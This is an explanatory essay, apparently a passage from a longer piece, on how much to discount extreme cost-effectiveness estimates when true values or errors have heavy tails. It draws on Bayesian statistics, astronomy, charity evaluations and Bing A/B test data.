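
The slope of a bell curve at V − T is −(V − T)/e² times its height there. The slope of f is therefore

f′(V) = −(1/e²) ∫ (V − T) p(T) φ(V − T) dT

Dividing the integral by f(V) gives the average error among plans with the estimate V, which is V minus the posterior mean. And f′(V)/f(V) is the slope of the logarithm of f. Rearranging gives

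posterior mean = V + e² × d/dV log f(V)

In the Student-t case, the errors are small compared with an estimate of 10, so the density of estimates near 10 is close to the density of true values, which is proportional to (1 + V²/2)^(−3/2). The slope of its logarithm is −3V/(2 + V²), or about −0.29 at V = 10, so the posterior mean is about 9.7. At V = 100 the slope is −0.03, so the discount shrinks even in absolute terms as the estimate grows.

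The Cauchy case uses the same formula with the roles reversed. An estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and the derivation requires only that one of the two follows a bell curve. If that one is the true value, with standard deviation s, the formula gives the average error, and the true value is what remains:

posterior mean = −s² × d/dV log f(V)

Far from zero, the density of estimates is now close to the Cauchy density, which is proportional to 1/(1 + V²). The slope of its logarithm at V = 10 is −20/101, so the posterior mean is about 0.2.

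### Rejecting the estimate or the prior

Statisticians call the Cauchy result *outlier rejection*. As the estimate gets more extreme, the posterior distribution approaches the prior, as if the planner had never seen the estimate. Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) gave early conditions for this.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on such conflicts. Models built on bell curves compromise between the two sources, and the result can be implausible given either one. In the example, the compromise is a true value of 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate. Models with heavy tails usually favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other. The planner in effect rejects the prior when values are Student-t, and rejects the estimate when errors are Cauchy. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution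 that the proofs cover fairly simple models and do not begin to address the complexity of those in routine use.

Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials because Bayes's rule then automatically discards earlier information that turns out to be irrelevant. They suggest light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". Their advice is good when the new data come from a trial with well-understood errors. It is risky for a speculative spreadsheet because a heavy-tailed prior combined with bell-curve errors, like the hybrid method tested at Meta, would barely correct a huge blunder.

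### When both tails are power laws

A planner will often suspect that true values and errors both have heavy tails. Suppose true values have a power-law tail with index a, errors have one with index b, and the two are independent. Suppose also that a is above 1, so that the average true value is finite.

When true values and errors both have power-law tails, one large deviation is much more likely than two. The chance that the true value and the error are both around V/2 falls roughly as V^−(a+b), faster than the chance that either one alone is around V. An extreme estimate V therefore almost always comes from either a true value near V with an ordinary error or an error near V with an ordinary true value.

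The density of a power law falls one power faster than the chance of exceeding a value, so the two densities fall as V^−(a+1) and V^−(b+1). Their ratio gives the odds:

odds that the estimate is real ≈ k × V^(b − a)

The constant k depends on the scales of the two distributions. The odds rise with the estimate if true values have the heavier tail (a below b), stay the same if the indexes are equal, and fall toward zero if errors have the heavier tail (a above b). In the last case, an extreme enough estimate is almost certainly false.

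Even so, its posterior mean can keep growing. If ordinary plans are worth about 0, the posterior mean is V times the chance that the estimate is real. When the odds are small, that chance is about equal to the odds, so

posterior mean ≈ V × k × V^(b − a) = k × V^(1 + b − a)

This grows without limit as long as a is less than b + 1. A higher estimate is less credible, but the value at stake rises faster than the credibility falls.

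The table shows posterior means when errors have a tail index of 1.5 and an estimate of 10 is equally likely to be real or false.

| Tail index of true values (a) | Estimate of 10 | Estimate of 1,000 | Estimate of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 800 | 94,000 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 91 | 990 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

At an index of 2.5, exactly b + 1, the posterior mean levels off. (The Student-t and Cauchy distributions above also have indexes that differ by exactly 1. If true values follow that Student-t and errors follow that Cauchy, the posterior mean levels off at π, or about 3.14, however large the estimate.)

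In the row for an index of 2, an estimate of 100,000 is false 99% of the time, yet the plan is worth 990 on average. A risk-neutral planner should prefer it to a plan that is reliably worth 500, and should prefer that reliable plan to one with an estimate of 1,000, which is worth only 91 on average. So the near-certainty that an estimate is wrong may not be enough reason to reject a plan, but it is a good reason to check the estimate. If a perfect check let the planner switch to the plan worth 500 whenever the estimate of 100,000 was false, the average result would rise from about 990 to about 1,485.

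But the figure of 990 comes entirely from the 1% chance that the estimate is real, so it depends on the assumption that the power law for true values continues to 100,000. If no plan of this kind could be worth more than 50,000, the estimate would have to be mostly error, and the posterior mean would be close to zero.

### When a higher estimate is worse news

In the Cauchy column of the first table, the posterior mean rises to about 0.75 at an estimate of 2.5 and then falls. A planner choosing between plans with estimates of 2.5 and 10 should therefore take the plan with the lower estimate, even though both estimates are equally noisy. If the errors were normally distributed, the posterior mean would always rise with the estimate.

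The difference is easiest to see when a plan can be worth only 0 or 10. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 20 is 4.5 times as likely when the plan is worth 10 as when it is worth 0, and an estimate of 100 is about 13,000 times as likely. If errors instead have a power-law tail with index 1.5, the ratio is 5.7 for an estimate of 20, but only 1.3 for 100 and 1.03 for 1,000. An estimate of 1,000 requires an error of either 990 or 1,000, and these are almost equally likely, so the planner learns almost nothing from that estimate about the plan's true value.

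*Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) states that the likelihood ratio in the two-value example never falls as the estimate rises, for any pair of true values, if and only if the error density is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward, which means that its tails fall at least as fast as an exponential curve. The bell curve is log-concave, but power laws are not. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds that the result holds whatever the distribution of true values, provided the errors are independent of them. With log-concave errors, the posterior mean therefore never falls as the estimate rises, and equally noisy plans keep their ranking under any prior.

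If true values are log-concave too, the average error also rises with the estimate, so larger estimates should be marked down more. This follows from a theorem of Efron's that *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) reviews. With heavy-tailed values, the markdown can instead shrink as the estimate grows. In the Student-t column, it falls from 0.9 at an estimate of 2.5 to 0.3 at an estimate of 10.

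Without log-concave errors, whether the ranking reverses depends on the prior. Milgrom proved in 1981 that higher estimates are better news under every prior only if the likelihood ratio always rises with the estimate. Chambers and Healy (2011) cite this result and prove a kind of converse in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*. For any prior that limits true values to a finite range, some well-behaved error distribution makes a higher estimate strictly worse news.

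Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, gives a condition that a planner can apply more directly. If true values have an upper limit and independent errors have a tail heavier than an exponential distribution's, then beyond a certain point, every increase in the estimate lowers both the plan's expected true value and the chance that its true value exceeds any given level. Many plans do have an upper limit. For example, a malaria programme can't prevent more deaths than malaria causes.

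Heinsalu applies the result to journal editors who accept papers based on referee reports, and to banks that choose borrowers by credit rating. An editor or a bank that lowers the cutoff may end up with a better set of papers or loans. Similarly, a foundation that funds only plans with very high estimates could end up with a better set of plans by lowering its cutoff.

Heinsalu shows that a reversal of the whole distribution is impossible if true values have no upper limit and estimates can be too low only by a limited amount. Some very large true values are then possible under the higher estimate but not under the lower one. This is consistent with the two-power-law result, where a higher estimate can be less likely to be real and still have the higher posterior mean.

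### Heavy tails from unknown noise

Errors can have a heavy tail even if each study's errors follow a bell curve, because the planner may not know how wide each curve is. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines 2,000 randomised trials of health programmes whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. A reader who knew which kind of trial produced a result would estimate the programme's true quality at 50% of the measured result in the first case and 10% in the second.

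A reader who doesn't know has to infer it from the result. If r is the probability that the trial was one of the precise ones, then

expected quality = r × 0.5 × result + (1 − r) × 0.1 × result

As the result rises from 2 to 4, r, the probability that the trial was precise, falls from about 50% to 8%, because precise trials rarely produce results that high. The formula gives an expected quality of 0.64 for a result of 2.5, but only 0.52 for a result of 4.5. Expected quality doesn't get back to 0.64 until the result reaches about 6.4.

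Neyman then lets the standard deviation of the error follow a lognormal distribution, with most trials between 1 and 3 but no upper limit. Now the expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and keeps falling as results get higher. No result can persuade the reader that a programme is probably in the top quarter. Neyman remarks that experimenters with rational readers would hope for results that are good but not extremely so.

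Karthik Tadepalli, a commenter, objects that this depends on true quality varying about as much as the noise. If the best programme is 10 standard deviations better than average, he argues, ordinary experimental error hardly matters. He adds that the error in a randomised trial should roughly follow a bell curve, as averages of many independent observations tend to do under the central limit theorem. Neyman replies that his heavy tail describes the reader's uncertainty about the width of that bell curve, which is hard to judge when studies are messy.

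Tadepalli's objection is strong for large, well-run trials, where analysts can calculate the width of the error from the data. If true values in that field have a heavy tail, an extreme result should keep most of its estimated value. But the central limit theorem applies only to sampling error, not to wrong assumptions or spreadsheet mistakes. For estimates built from guesses, Neyman's assumption of unknown noise is more realistic.

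### Telling the two tails apart

A planner can't tell from the estimates alone how much to discount them. If either the true values or the errors have a power-law tail and the other has a light tail, the estimates will have a power-law tail either way. Suppose the estimates have a tail index of 1.5. If the power law comes from the true values, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a plan with an estimate of 100 is worth about 99.975. If the power law comes from the errors, and the true values follow that bell curve, the same plan is worth about 0.025.

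This also limits what Tweedie's formula can do. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where researchers estimate the effects of huge numbers of DNA variants. They need no prior only because they assume the errors are normally distributed with a known variance. A planner who wrongly assumes the same about spreadsheet estimates with heavy-tailed errors will mistake large errors for excellent plans.

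Repeat estimates are more informative. When the errors are independent, a second estimate of the plan that scored 100 will probably be near 100 if the plan is good and near 0 if the first estimate was a mistake. A second estimate that reuses the same data or assumptions may repeat the mistake.

Even a planner who can separate the two tails has few cases to measure them with. Fúquene and colleagues point out that prior information can be substantial about a distribution's centre and spread but is very weak about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of cases in the tail, so an index of 1.5 estimated from 25 extreme cases has a standard error of 0.3. The odds that an estimate is real change as V^(b − a), so an error of 0.3 in either index makes the odds wrong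 by a factor of 4 when a planner extrapolates to estimates 100 times larger.

All these results also assume that errors are independent of true values. Chambers and Healy show that without this assumption, an estimate above the prior mean can lead to a posterior mean below it. In their example, true values are spread evenly between −11 and 11, so the prior mean is 0. The error is at most 1 in either direction for plans worth 0 or more, but up to 11 in either direction for harmful plans. Given an estimate of 1, the posterior mean is −7/8. The planner should expect the plan to do harm because so many harmful plans could have produced that estimate.

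Error can also depend on true value in a much more ordinary way. If an analyst estimates a plan's value by multiplying several factors and overstates one of them by half, the error is 50 for a plan truly worth 100 and 5,000 for a plan truly worth 10,000. The error grows with the true value, so a model that adds independent errors to true values doesn't describe these estimates.

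## When errors multiply and when estimates contain blunders

Most cost-effectiveness estimates multiply and divide their inputs, so it is natural to describe an error as a factor, such as an estimate that is twice the true value or a third of it. These factors can be large. In GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, correcting one input multiplied the estimated cost of deworming by seven.

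If V is the estimate, T the true value and E the error factor, then V = T × E. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln V = ln T + ln E

ln E is itself the sum of the log errors in the inputs, so E is roughly lognormal if there are many independent inputs and none dominates. Let s be the standard deviation of ln E. A *twofold error* means that s is ln 2, or 0.69, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between half and twice the true value. Four inputs with independent twofold errors produce a fourfold error in the result, because the variances add and √4 × ln 2 = ln 4. If one wrong assumption caused all four errors, the result would have a sixteenfold error.

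### Shrinking the logarithm

The shrinkage formula for bell curves applies to the logarithms, as GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) suggests. If the prior median is 1, the posterior median is V^w, where w is the same weight as before, now calculated from the spreads of the logarithms.

Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the true values and of the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The weight is then 0.5. An estimate of 1,000 has a logarithm of 3, which shrinks to 1.5, so the posterior median is 10^1.5, or about 32.

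The posterior mean is about 119, much higher than the median of 32. The base-10 logarithm of the value has a posterior standard deviation of 0.71, so a result one standard deviation above the median is worth 161, and one the same distance below is worth 6. The higher result is 129 above the median, while the lower is only 25 below it. In general, the mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(half the variance of its natural logarithm), which here is 32 × exp(1.33).

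A planner who maximises expected value should use 119. If a rival is reliably worth 60, the planner should choose the uncertain plan, even though it has about a 65% chance of being worth less. Over many such choices, the uncertain plans would average 119. A mathematical note on GiveWell's blog derives only the posterior logarithm. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to GiveWell, points out that converting that logarithm back into ordinary units understates the expected value.

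The understatement is worst for the noisiest estimates. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* compares malaria nets, with a weight of 0.9, to a speculative charity that wants to build a friendly AI, with a weight of 0.1. It calculates that the AI charity's estimate would have to exceed 10^25 DALYs averted per dollar to beat the nets, but this calculation compares medians. If true values have a spread of one order of magnitude, comparing means lowers the threshold by a factor of a billion, to about 10^16, which is still implausibly high.

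The same essay shows how easy it is to assume a prior without noticing. It starts from an old GiveWell estimate of $45 per DALY for malaria nets and converts it to 2,222 DALYs per $100,000. It then multiplies the logarithm of that number by 0.9 and converts back, for a corrected figure of $97 per DALY. Multiplying the logarithm by 0.9 shrinks the estimate toward 1, so this assumes that a typical programme averts one DALY per $100,000. The same steps would give $61 using DALYs per $1,000 and $122 using DALYs per $1 million.

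### What "unbiased" means for a factor

GiveWell's 2011 post describes an unbiased estimate as one as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the error E is lognormal, its *median* is then 1. Its mean is higher, because doubling a figure adds more than halving it takes away. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the mean is about 14. The note on GiveWell's blog says that the error has a mean of 1, but the formula in the note gives the error a median of 1.

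If the errors average 1, most estimates are too low, and the posterior mean for an estimate of 1,000 is about 448 instead of 119. A planner therefore has to know which kind of unbiasedness the estimates have. Unbiased inputs don't guarantee that the errors average 1. Suppose a cost estimate is equally likely to be 50% too low or 50% too high. It is right on average, but dividing by it makes the estimated value per dollar either 2 or 0.67 times the true figure, which is 33% too high on average.

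### Shrinking the inputs instead

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes adjusting the inputs before multiplying them, which can work better than shrinking the final figure. Suppose a plan's value is the product of two factors, each with a prior median of 1 and the same spread of true values. The planner knows the first factor exactly but estimates the second with an error as spread out as its true values.

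An estimate of 100 could then be 100 × 1, 10 × 10 or 1 × 100. Shrinking only the second factor gives posterior medians of 100, 32 and 10. A planner who sees only the final figure has to give all three plans the same posterior median, about 22. It therefore helps to check which input makes an estimate extreme before accepting it.

### Power-law values with lognormal errors

With a lognormal prior, unlike a power-law prior, the discount grows with the estimate. In the example above, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks by 88% and one of 100,000 by 98.8%. An estimate of 10 rises to 12 because the average plan is worth 14, even though the median plan is worth 1.

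Let t = ln T and v = ln V. If true values follow a power law with tail index a, the density of t is proportional to exp(−a t). Multiplying by the bell curve for the error gives

posterior density of t ∝ exp(−a t − (v − t)²/2s²)

Completing the square turns this into a single bell curve:

posterior density of t ∝ exp(−(t − (v − a s²))²/2s²)

Its centre is v − a s² and its standard deviation is s. The posterior median is therefore V × exp(−a s²), and the mean is higher by a factor of exp(s²/2):

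posterior mean = V × exp(−(a − ½)s²)

When errors multiply, the planner keeps the same fraction of the estimate however large the estimate is. With a tail index of 1.5, that fraction is 0.62 for a twofold error and 0.30 for a threefold error.

The fraction is constant because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Whatever a plan is worth, plans worth half as much are more common by the same factor, so a twofold overestimate is as likely to explain an estimate of 1 million as one of 1,000. Proportional errors therefore never become negligible as estimates grow, unlike the fixed-size bell-curve errors in the previous section.

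*Mitigating Eddington and Malmquist Biases in Latent-Inclination Regression of the Tully-Fisher Relation* (Fu, 2025) reaches the same result in astronomy with a formula equivalent to Tweedie's. On a logarithmic scale, the density of a power law has a constant slope, so the gap between a measurement and the average true value for that measurement is also constant.

If the errors average 1, the estimates are typically lower to begin with, and the formula becomes

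posterior mean = V × exp(−(a − 1)s²)

The table gives the fraction of an extreme estimate that the planner keeps.

| Tail index of true values | Twofold error, median 1 | Threefold error, median 1 | Twofold error, mean 1 | Threefold error, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The discount rises steeply with the size of the error because it depends on the square of s. With a tail index of 1.5 and a median error of 1, a tenfold error makes the posterior mean only 0.5% of the estimate. The formula holds only for estimates large enough that the posterior bell curve lies well above the minimum value. With a tenfold error and a minimum of 1, an estimate of 1,000 is too small, and the formula gives a posterior mean of 5 when the actual one is about 15.

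Astronomers make this correction when they estimate the masses of galaxy clusters from visible features, such as the number of galaxies. Light clusters far outnumber heavy ones, so a cluster that looks heavy is probably lighter than it looks. Norton, Adams and Evrard (2023), in *Cluster Cosmology Redux*, give a formula that covers both priors. For a plan's value it becomes

ln(posterior mean) = (ln V − (a − ½)s²) / (1 + c s²)

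where −a is the slope of the log density of t at T = 1, and c measures how quickly that slope steepens. A power law has c = 0, which gives the constant fraction. A lognormal prior with a median of 1 has a = 0 and c equal to 1 over its log variance, which gives the 119 from before. For a cluster that appears to have their reference mass, the figures that Norton and colleagues use imply a discount of about 14%.

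### How much the choice of prior matters

Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, applied both priors to charities, measuring value in multiples of a cash-transfer charity. The rough estimates were 20,000 for campaigns to help farmed animals and 10^40 for work on existential risk. With a tail index of 1.5 and a twofold error, these become 12,400 and 6.2 × 10^39, so both keep 62%. With a lognormal prior that has a spread of one order of magnitude, the posterior means are about 11,000 and 6 × 10^36. The first estimate keeps 55% and the second keeps 0.06%. (Dickens reports medians for the lognormal, which are about a fifth lower.)

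Dickens prefers the lognormal, partly because a power law can make $1 spent on AI safety worth more than $90 quadrillion spent on cash transfers. Disliking this result is weak evidence about how values are distributed, and Dickens concedes that it "isn't great reasoning". Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, recommends a mixture of several priors whose weights change with the evidence. Suppose a planner initially gives the lognormal a 90% chance and the power law 10%. The lognormal remains more likely for ordinary estimates, but the two become equally likely when an estimate reaches about 40 million. For much higher estimates, the power law dominates despite its low initial probability, and the discount becomes nearly constant.

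Here too, a list of estimates won't show how noisy they are. *Non-Gaussian Scatter in Cluster Scaling Relations* (2009) shows that a power law blurred by lognormal error is still a power law, with the same index and a higher amplitude. With an index of 1.5 and a twofold error, about 72% more estimates than true values exceed any high threshold.

### Adding blunders

A lognormal distribution is a poor model of blunders such as misread tables and misplaced decimal points. Lognormal errors that are typically twofold almost never inflate an estimate 100-fold, but mixing up units easily can. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses such mistakes in calculations of catastrophic risk. Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If the argument behind it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a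 flaw is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often people make mistakes. Hospital studies imply that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, largely from rounding and transcription. Audits find errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. At that rate, about 10% of models with 100 steps would contain at least one mistake. Most mistakes change the answer only slightly, so the rate of huge blunders must be much lower.

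Suppose true values follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, so the average plan is worth 3. The planner estimates 99% of plans accurately and overestimates the other 1% by a factor of 100. Out of 100,000 plans, about 99 have accurate estimates above 100. All 1,000 inflated estimates are also above 100, because even the worst plan is worth 1. Only about 9% of the estimates above 100 are accurate.

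The real ones average 300, since the mean of this power law above any point is three times that point. The inflated ones also average 300 as reported, but their true average is 3. The whole group is therefore worth

0.09 × 300 + 0.91 × 3 ≈ 30

The planner should expect an outlier to be worth a tenth of its reported value, and any given outlier is probably a blunder. But outliers are worth, on average, ten times as much as the average plan. If the alternative is a plan reliably worth 20, the planner should choose the outlier unless there is time to check it first.

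A plan with a lower score can still be better than the outlier. In this model, a plan with a score of 90 can't be a blunder, so it is worth 90. The chance that an estimate is free of blunders is 9% at every score above 100, so a plan needs a score above about 900 to have an expected value above 90. In practice, blunders vary in size, so the drop at 100 would be less sharp.

There is a general formula behind these figures. When values follow a power law, an error that multiplies the estimate by E is overrepresented among extreme estimates by a factor of E^a. For a 100-fold blunder and an index of 1.5, that is 1,000. Averaging the true value V/E with these weights gives

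posterior mean = V × (average of E^(a−1)) / (average of E^a)

For lognormal errors with a median of 1, this reduces to the earlier fraction, exp(−(a − ½)s²). For the blunders, it gives 1.09/10.99 = 0.099. If a method makes independent errors of both kinds, the fractions multiply. With twofold ordinary errors as well as the blunders, an estimate of 10,000 is worth about 610.

The formula works only if the average of E^a is finite. If blunder sizes have a heavier power-law tail than the true values, the fraction the planner keeps falls toward zero, as with additive errors.

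### Changing the blunder rate

The value of an outlier depends heavily on how often blunders happen. The table uses the same power law and the same 100-fold blunders.

| Share of estimates inflated 100-fold | Share of estimates above 100 that are real | Average true value when the reported average is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 91% | 273 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 151 |
| 1% | 9% | 30 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.7 |

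The planner should choose a rival reliably worth 20 over the outliers once the blunder rate passes about 1.6%. Few planners know their own rate that precisely. A planner who is unsure of the rate should judge a single outlier using the average of the possible rates. If 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is about 5% and the outlier is worth about 8.5. This is much closer to its value at a 10% rate (5.7) than at a 0.1% rate (151), because an estimate above 100 is evidence that blunders are common.

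The size of the blunder matters too. If 1% of estimates are 10 times too high rather than 100 times, 76% of the estimates above 100 are real. Blunders that make estimates too low hardly affect the top of the list, though they can hide excellent plans further down.

An outlying estimate can also be nearly worthless as evidence. In an example from *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an invention has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise about equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analysis gives 100, the invention's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. The planner should still prefer this invention to an identical one that nobody has analysed, but almost any real advantage of another option would outweigh the difference.

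### Errors shared by all the options

If every estimate uses the same figure for the value of a year of healthy life, an error in that figure changes neither the ranking of the plans nor the ratio between any two of them. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* makes a similar point, that uncertainty affecting two estimates symmetrically can probably be left out when comparing them. The shared error still matters when the planner compares the plans with an outside option, such as keeping the money.

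The blunder example changes if all the plans share the same error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone used the wrong units in a spreadsheet behind all 1,000 estimates, making every one 100 times too high. If most scores are below 10 and one is 300, the shared blunder can't have happened, because it would have put every score above 100. The posterior mean for the outlier is therefore 300, instead of about 30 as in the first example, even though the average blunder rate per plan is 1% in both. If every score is above 100, the planner should suspect an error in the spreadsheet.

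Errors are hardest to handle when only some of the options share them. If ten speculative plans rely on the same inflated assumption, all ten can rank at the top. The similarity of their estimates is no evidence that any of them is good, so the planner has to check the assumption itself.

A planner can't tell from the number of high estimates whether the errors are shared. *Observational Probes of Cosmic Acceleration* (2012) shows that when masses follow a power law, a shift in all the measurements has the same effect on the counts as extra random scatter. For plans with a tail index of 1.5, twofold independent errors produce as many high estimates as a shared error that makes every estimate 43% too high. The planner should take 38% off an extreme estimate if the errors are independent and 30% if they are shared, in which case the ranking is also exactly right.

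Astronomers recently faced a similar problem with galaxies that the James Webb Space Telescope found in the early universe. If the estimates were right, one of these galaxies would have had to turn well over 100% of its available gas into stars. *Statistics meet systematics* (Krishnan and Abazajian, 2025) calculates how much of this excess could be due to error. Small clumps of dark matter greatly outnumber large ones, so random errors push about four times as much mass up across the galaxy's threshold as down. This raises the expected density of stars in such galaxies by 80%, which is not enough to remove the conflict.

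Most of the remaining gap arises because different models for converting a galaxy's light into a mass give very different masses for the same galaxy. Krishnan and Abazajian treat this disagreement as a possible shift in the mass, separate from the random scatter. Once they include it, the most massive galaxies largely stop conflicting with standard cosmology.

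## How much true values and errors vary in large collections of results

A heavy tail in a set of estimates can come from either the true values or the errors. A planner can separate the two with a second, independent estimate of each plan, or with reliable knowledge of how large the errors are. Online experiments and clinical trials usually provide at least one of these. Most cost-effectiveness estimates in charity and public policy come with neither, so researchers have to rely more on judgement.

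### Separating true differences from error

Suppose a planner has two estimates of every plan, and their errors are independent of each other and of the true values. The two estimates of a plan have only its true value in common, so their covariance is the variance of true values, s². Each estimate has a variance of s² + e², where e is the standard deviation of the errors. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is therefore

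correlation = s² / (s² + e²)

This is the shrinkage weight w. If the correlation is 0.6, the best straight-line prediction of a plan's true value is 60% as far from the mean as the estimate is, whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

Plotting the second estimates against the first also shows whether extreme estimates shrink more than ordinary ones. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the average second estimate rises in a straight line with the first. If only the true values have a heavy tail, the line gets steeper at the extremes, and if only the errors do, it flattens or turns back toward the overall average.

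Online companies can get both estimates from a single experiment. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from Coey and Cunningham, who randomly split each experiment in two and use one half's result to predict the other's. Each half has twice the error variance of the full experiment, so the planner has to adjust the weight. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between the halves implies a weight of 0.67 for the full experiment. Splitting also can't reveal errors that both halves share. If a bug inflates clicks on a new page, both halves will show the same false gain.

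If the planner knows the distribution of the errors, one estimate per plan is enough. For any quantity X, let ψ(t) be the average of exp(itX), a function that determines X's whole distribution. When independent quantities are added, these functions multiply, so for bell-curve errors

ψ of true values = (ψ of estimates) / exp(−e²t²/2)

The planner can therefore recover the shape of the distribution of true values as well as its spread. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) use this argument for experiments with millions of users, where the errors closely follow a bell curve of known width. They point out that if the error distribution is unknown, the argument needs more data or further assumptions.

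### Charitable and policy programmes

Much of the case for huge differences between charitable programmes comes from a reference work on health in poor countries, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) uses estimates for 108 interventions from its second edition. They range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. On these figures, the best intervention averts 15,000 times as many DALYs per dollar as the worst and 60 times as many as the median. If a funder spent the same amount on each intervention, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefits.

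Ord acknowledges that the true values may vary less than the estimates. He argues that even if the best interventions are only a tenth as good as they look and the worst are ten times better, the best are still 150 times as good as the worst. This correction removes about half of the range on a logarithmic scale, which is how much shrinkage would remove if the errors varied as much as the true values. Few funders are choosing between the best programme and the worst, however. The same shrinkage would cut the best programme's advantage over the median from 60 times to about 8.

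Benjamin Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (80,000 Hours, 2023) extends the comparison to other fields. In seven large sets of estimates, covering health, education, US social policy and climate change, the top 2.5% of interventions are about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Todd prefers to compare with the mean because a funder choosing at random would get that result on average.

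Todd then allows for regression to the mean and for other funders having already taken some of the best opportunities. He guesses that the top 2.5% are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. A simple model shows how large the errors would have to be to justify this guess.

Suppose true values and errors are both lognormal. Let S be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the estimates, and s that of the true values. If a planner picks the top 2.5% by estimate, their average true value is

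Φ(s²/S − 1.96) / 0.025

times the overall mean, where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. In the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, the mean is 17 DALYs per $1,000 and the median is 4, which implies that S is about 1.7. The table keeps S at 1.7 and changes only how much of it comes from error.

| Typical error in an estimate | True advantage of the top 2.5% over the mean |
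|---|---|
| None | 16 times |
| Twofold | 12 times |
| Threefold | 6.6 times |
| Fourfold | 3.3 times |
| Fivefold | 1.5 times |

Todd's range of 3 to 10 corresponds to typical errors of 2.3-fold to 4.1-fold. These seem plausible for estimates with several uncertain inputs, but the list of estimates would look the same in every row. Todd illustrates this sensitivity with a different method, borrowed from Greg Lewis, in which the top interventions are worth about half their estimates if the estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, but only a fiftieth if the correlation is 0.5.

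The UK Education Endowment Foundation's estimates for teaching methods give some indication of how much error matters. Most come from meta-analyses that pool many studies, and the top 2.5% are only 2.2 times the mean, compared with 20 times in a set of 41 education programmes in poorer countries. Todd suggests that pooling reduces the noise, but also that the British list covers a narrower range of programmes, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to error. The malaria-net estimate in the original data, the best test he offers, later fell by a factor of about 15.

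Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a power law to 93 estimates from the third edition and got a tail index of 1.11. The power law fits well, but Dickens says a lognormal distribution may fit too. With 93 estimates, the index has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data can't rule out an index of 1, at which the mean is infinite.

Dickens's simulations suggest that the true values have a thinner tail than the estimates. This is consistent with the earlier result that lognormal errors don't change the index of a power law, because that result applies only to the far tail. A fit to 93 programmes depends mostly on ordinary ones, where error widens the distribution.

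The title of Dickens's post is therefore too strong. The estimates are consistent with a power law, but the true values may not follow one. For an intervention estimated at 60 times the median, with threefold errors, a planner should keep about 48% of the estimate if the true values follow a power law with an index of 1.11, but only about 26% if they are lognormal with an S of 1.7.

### Online experiments

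The errors are much better understood at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The 2018 draft by Azevedo and colleagues analyses 1,466 experiments, each measuring how a change to the site affected the share of searches where users found what they wanted. The average experiment had about 19 million users and a standard error of 0.029%.

Most of the changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the results spans 0.036%, and sampling error alone, with a standard deviation of 0.029%, would spread it over about 0.039%. Chance can therefore explain nearly all of the variation among ordinary results. It explains practically none of the best result, a gain of 1.525%, which is more than 50 times the average standard error.

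Azevedo and colleagues fitted a Student-t distribution to the true effects and estimated a tail index of 1.15. For three other short-term measures, the index was between 0.84 and 1.32. It was about 4 for two long-term measures of how much people used the site, so the tail's heaviness depends on how the planner measures value. The final version of the paper is *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes the paper's finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

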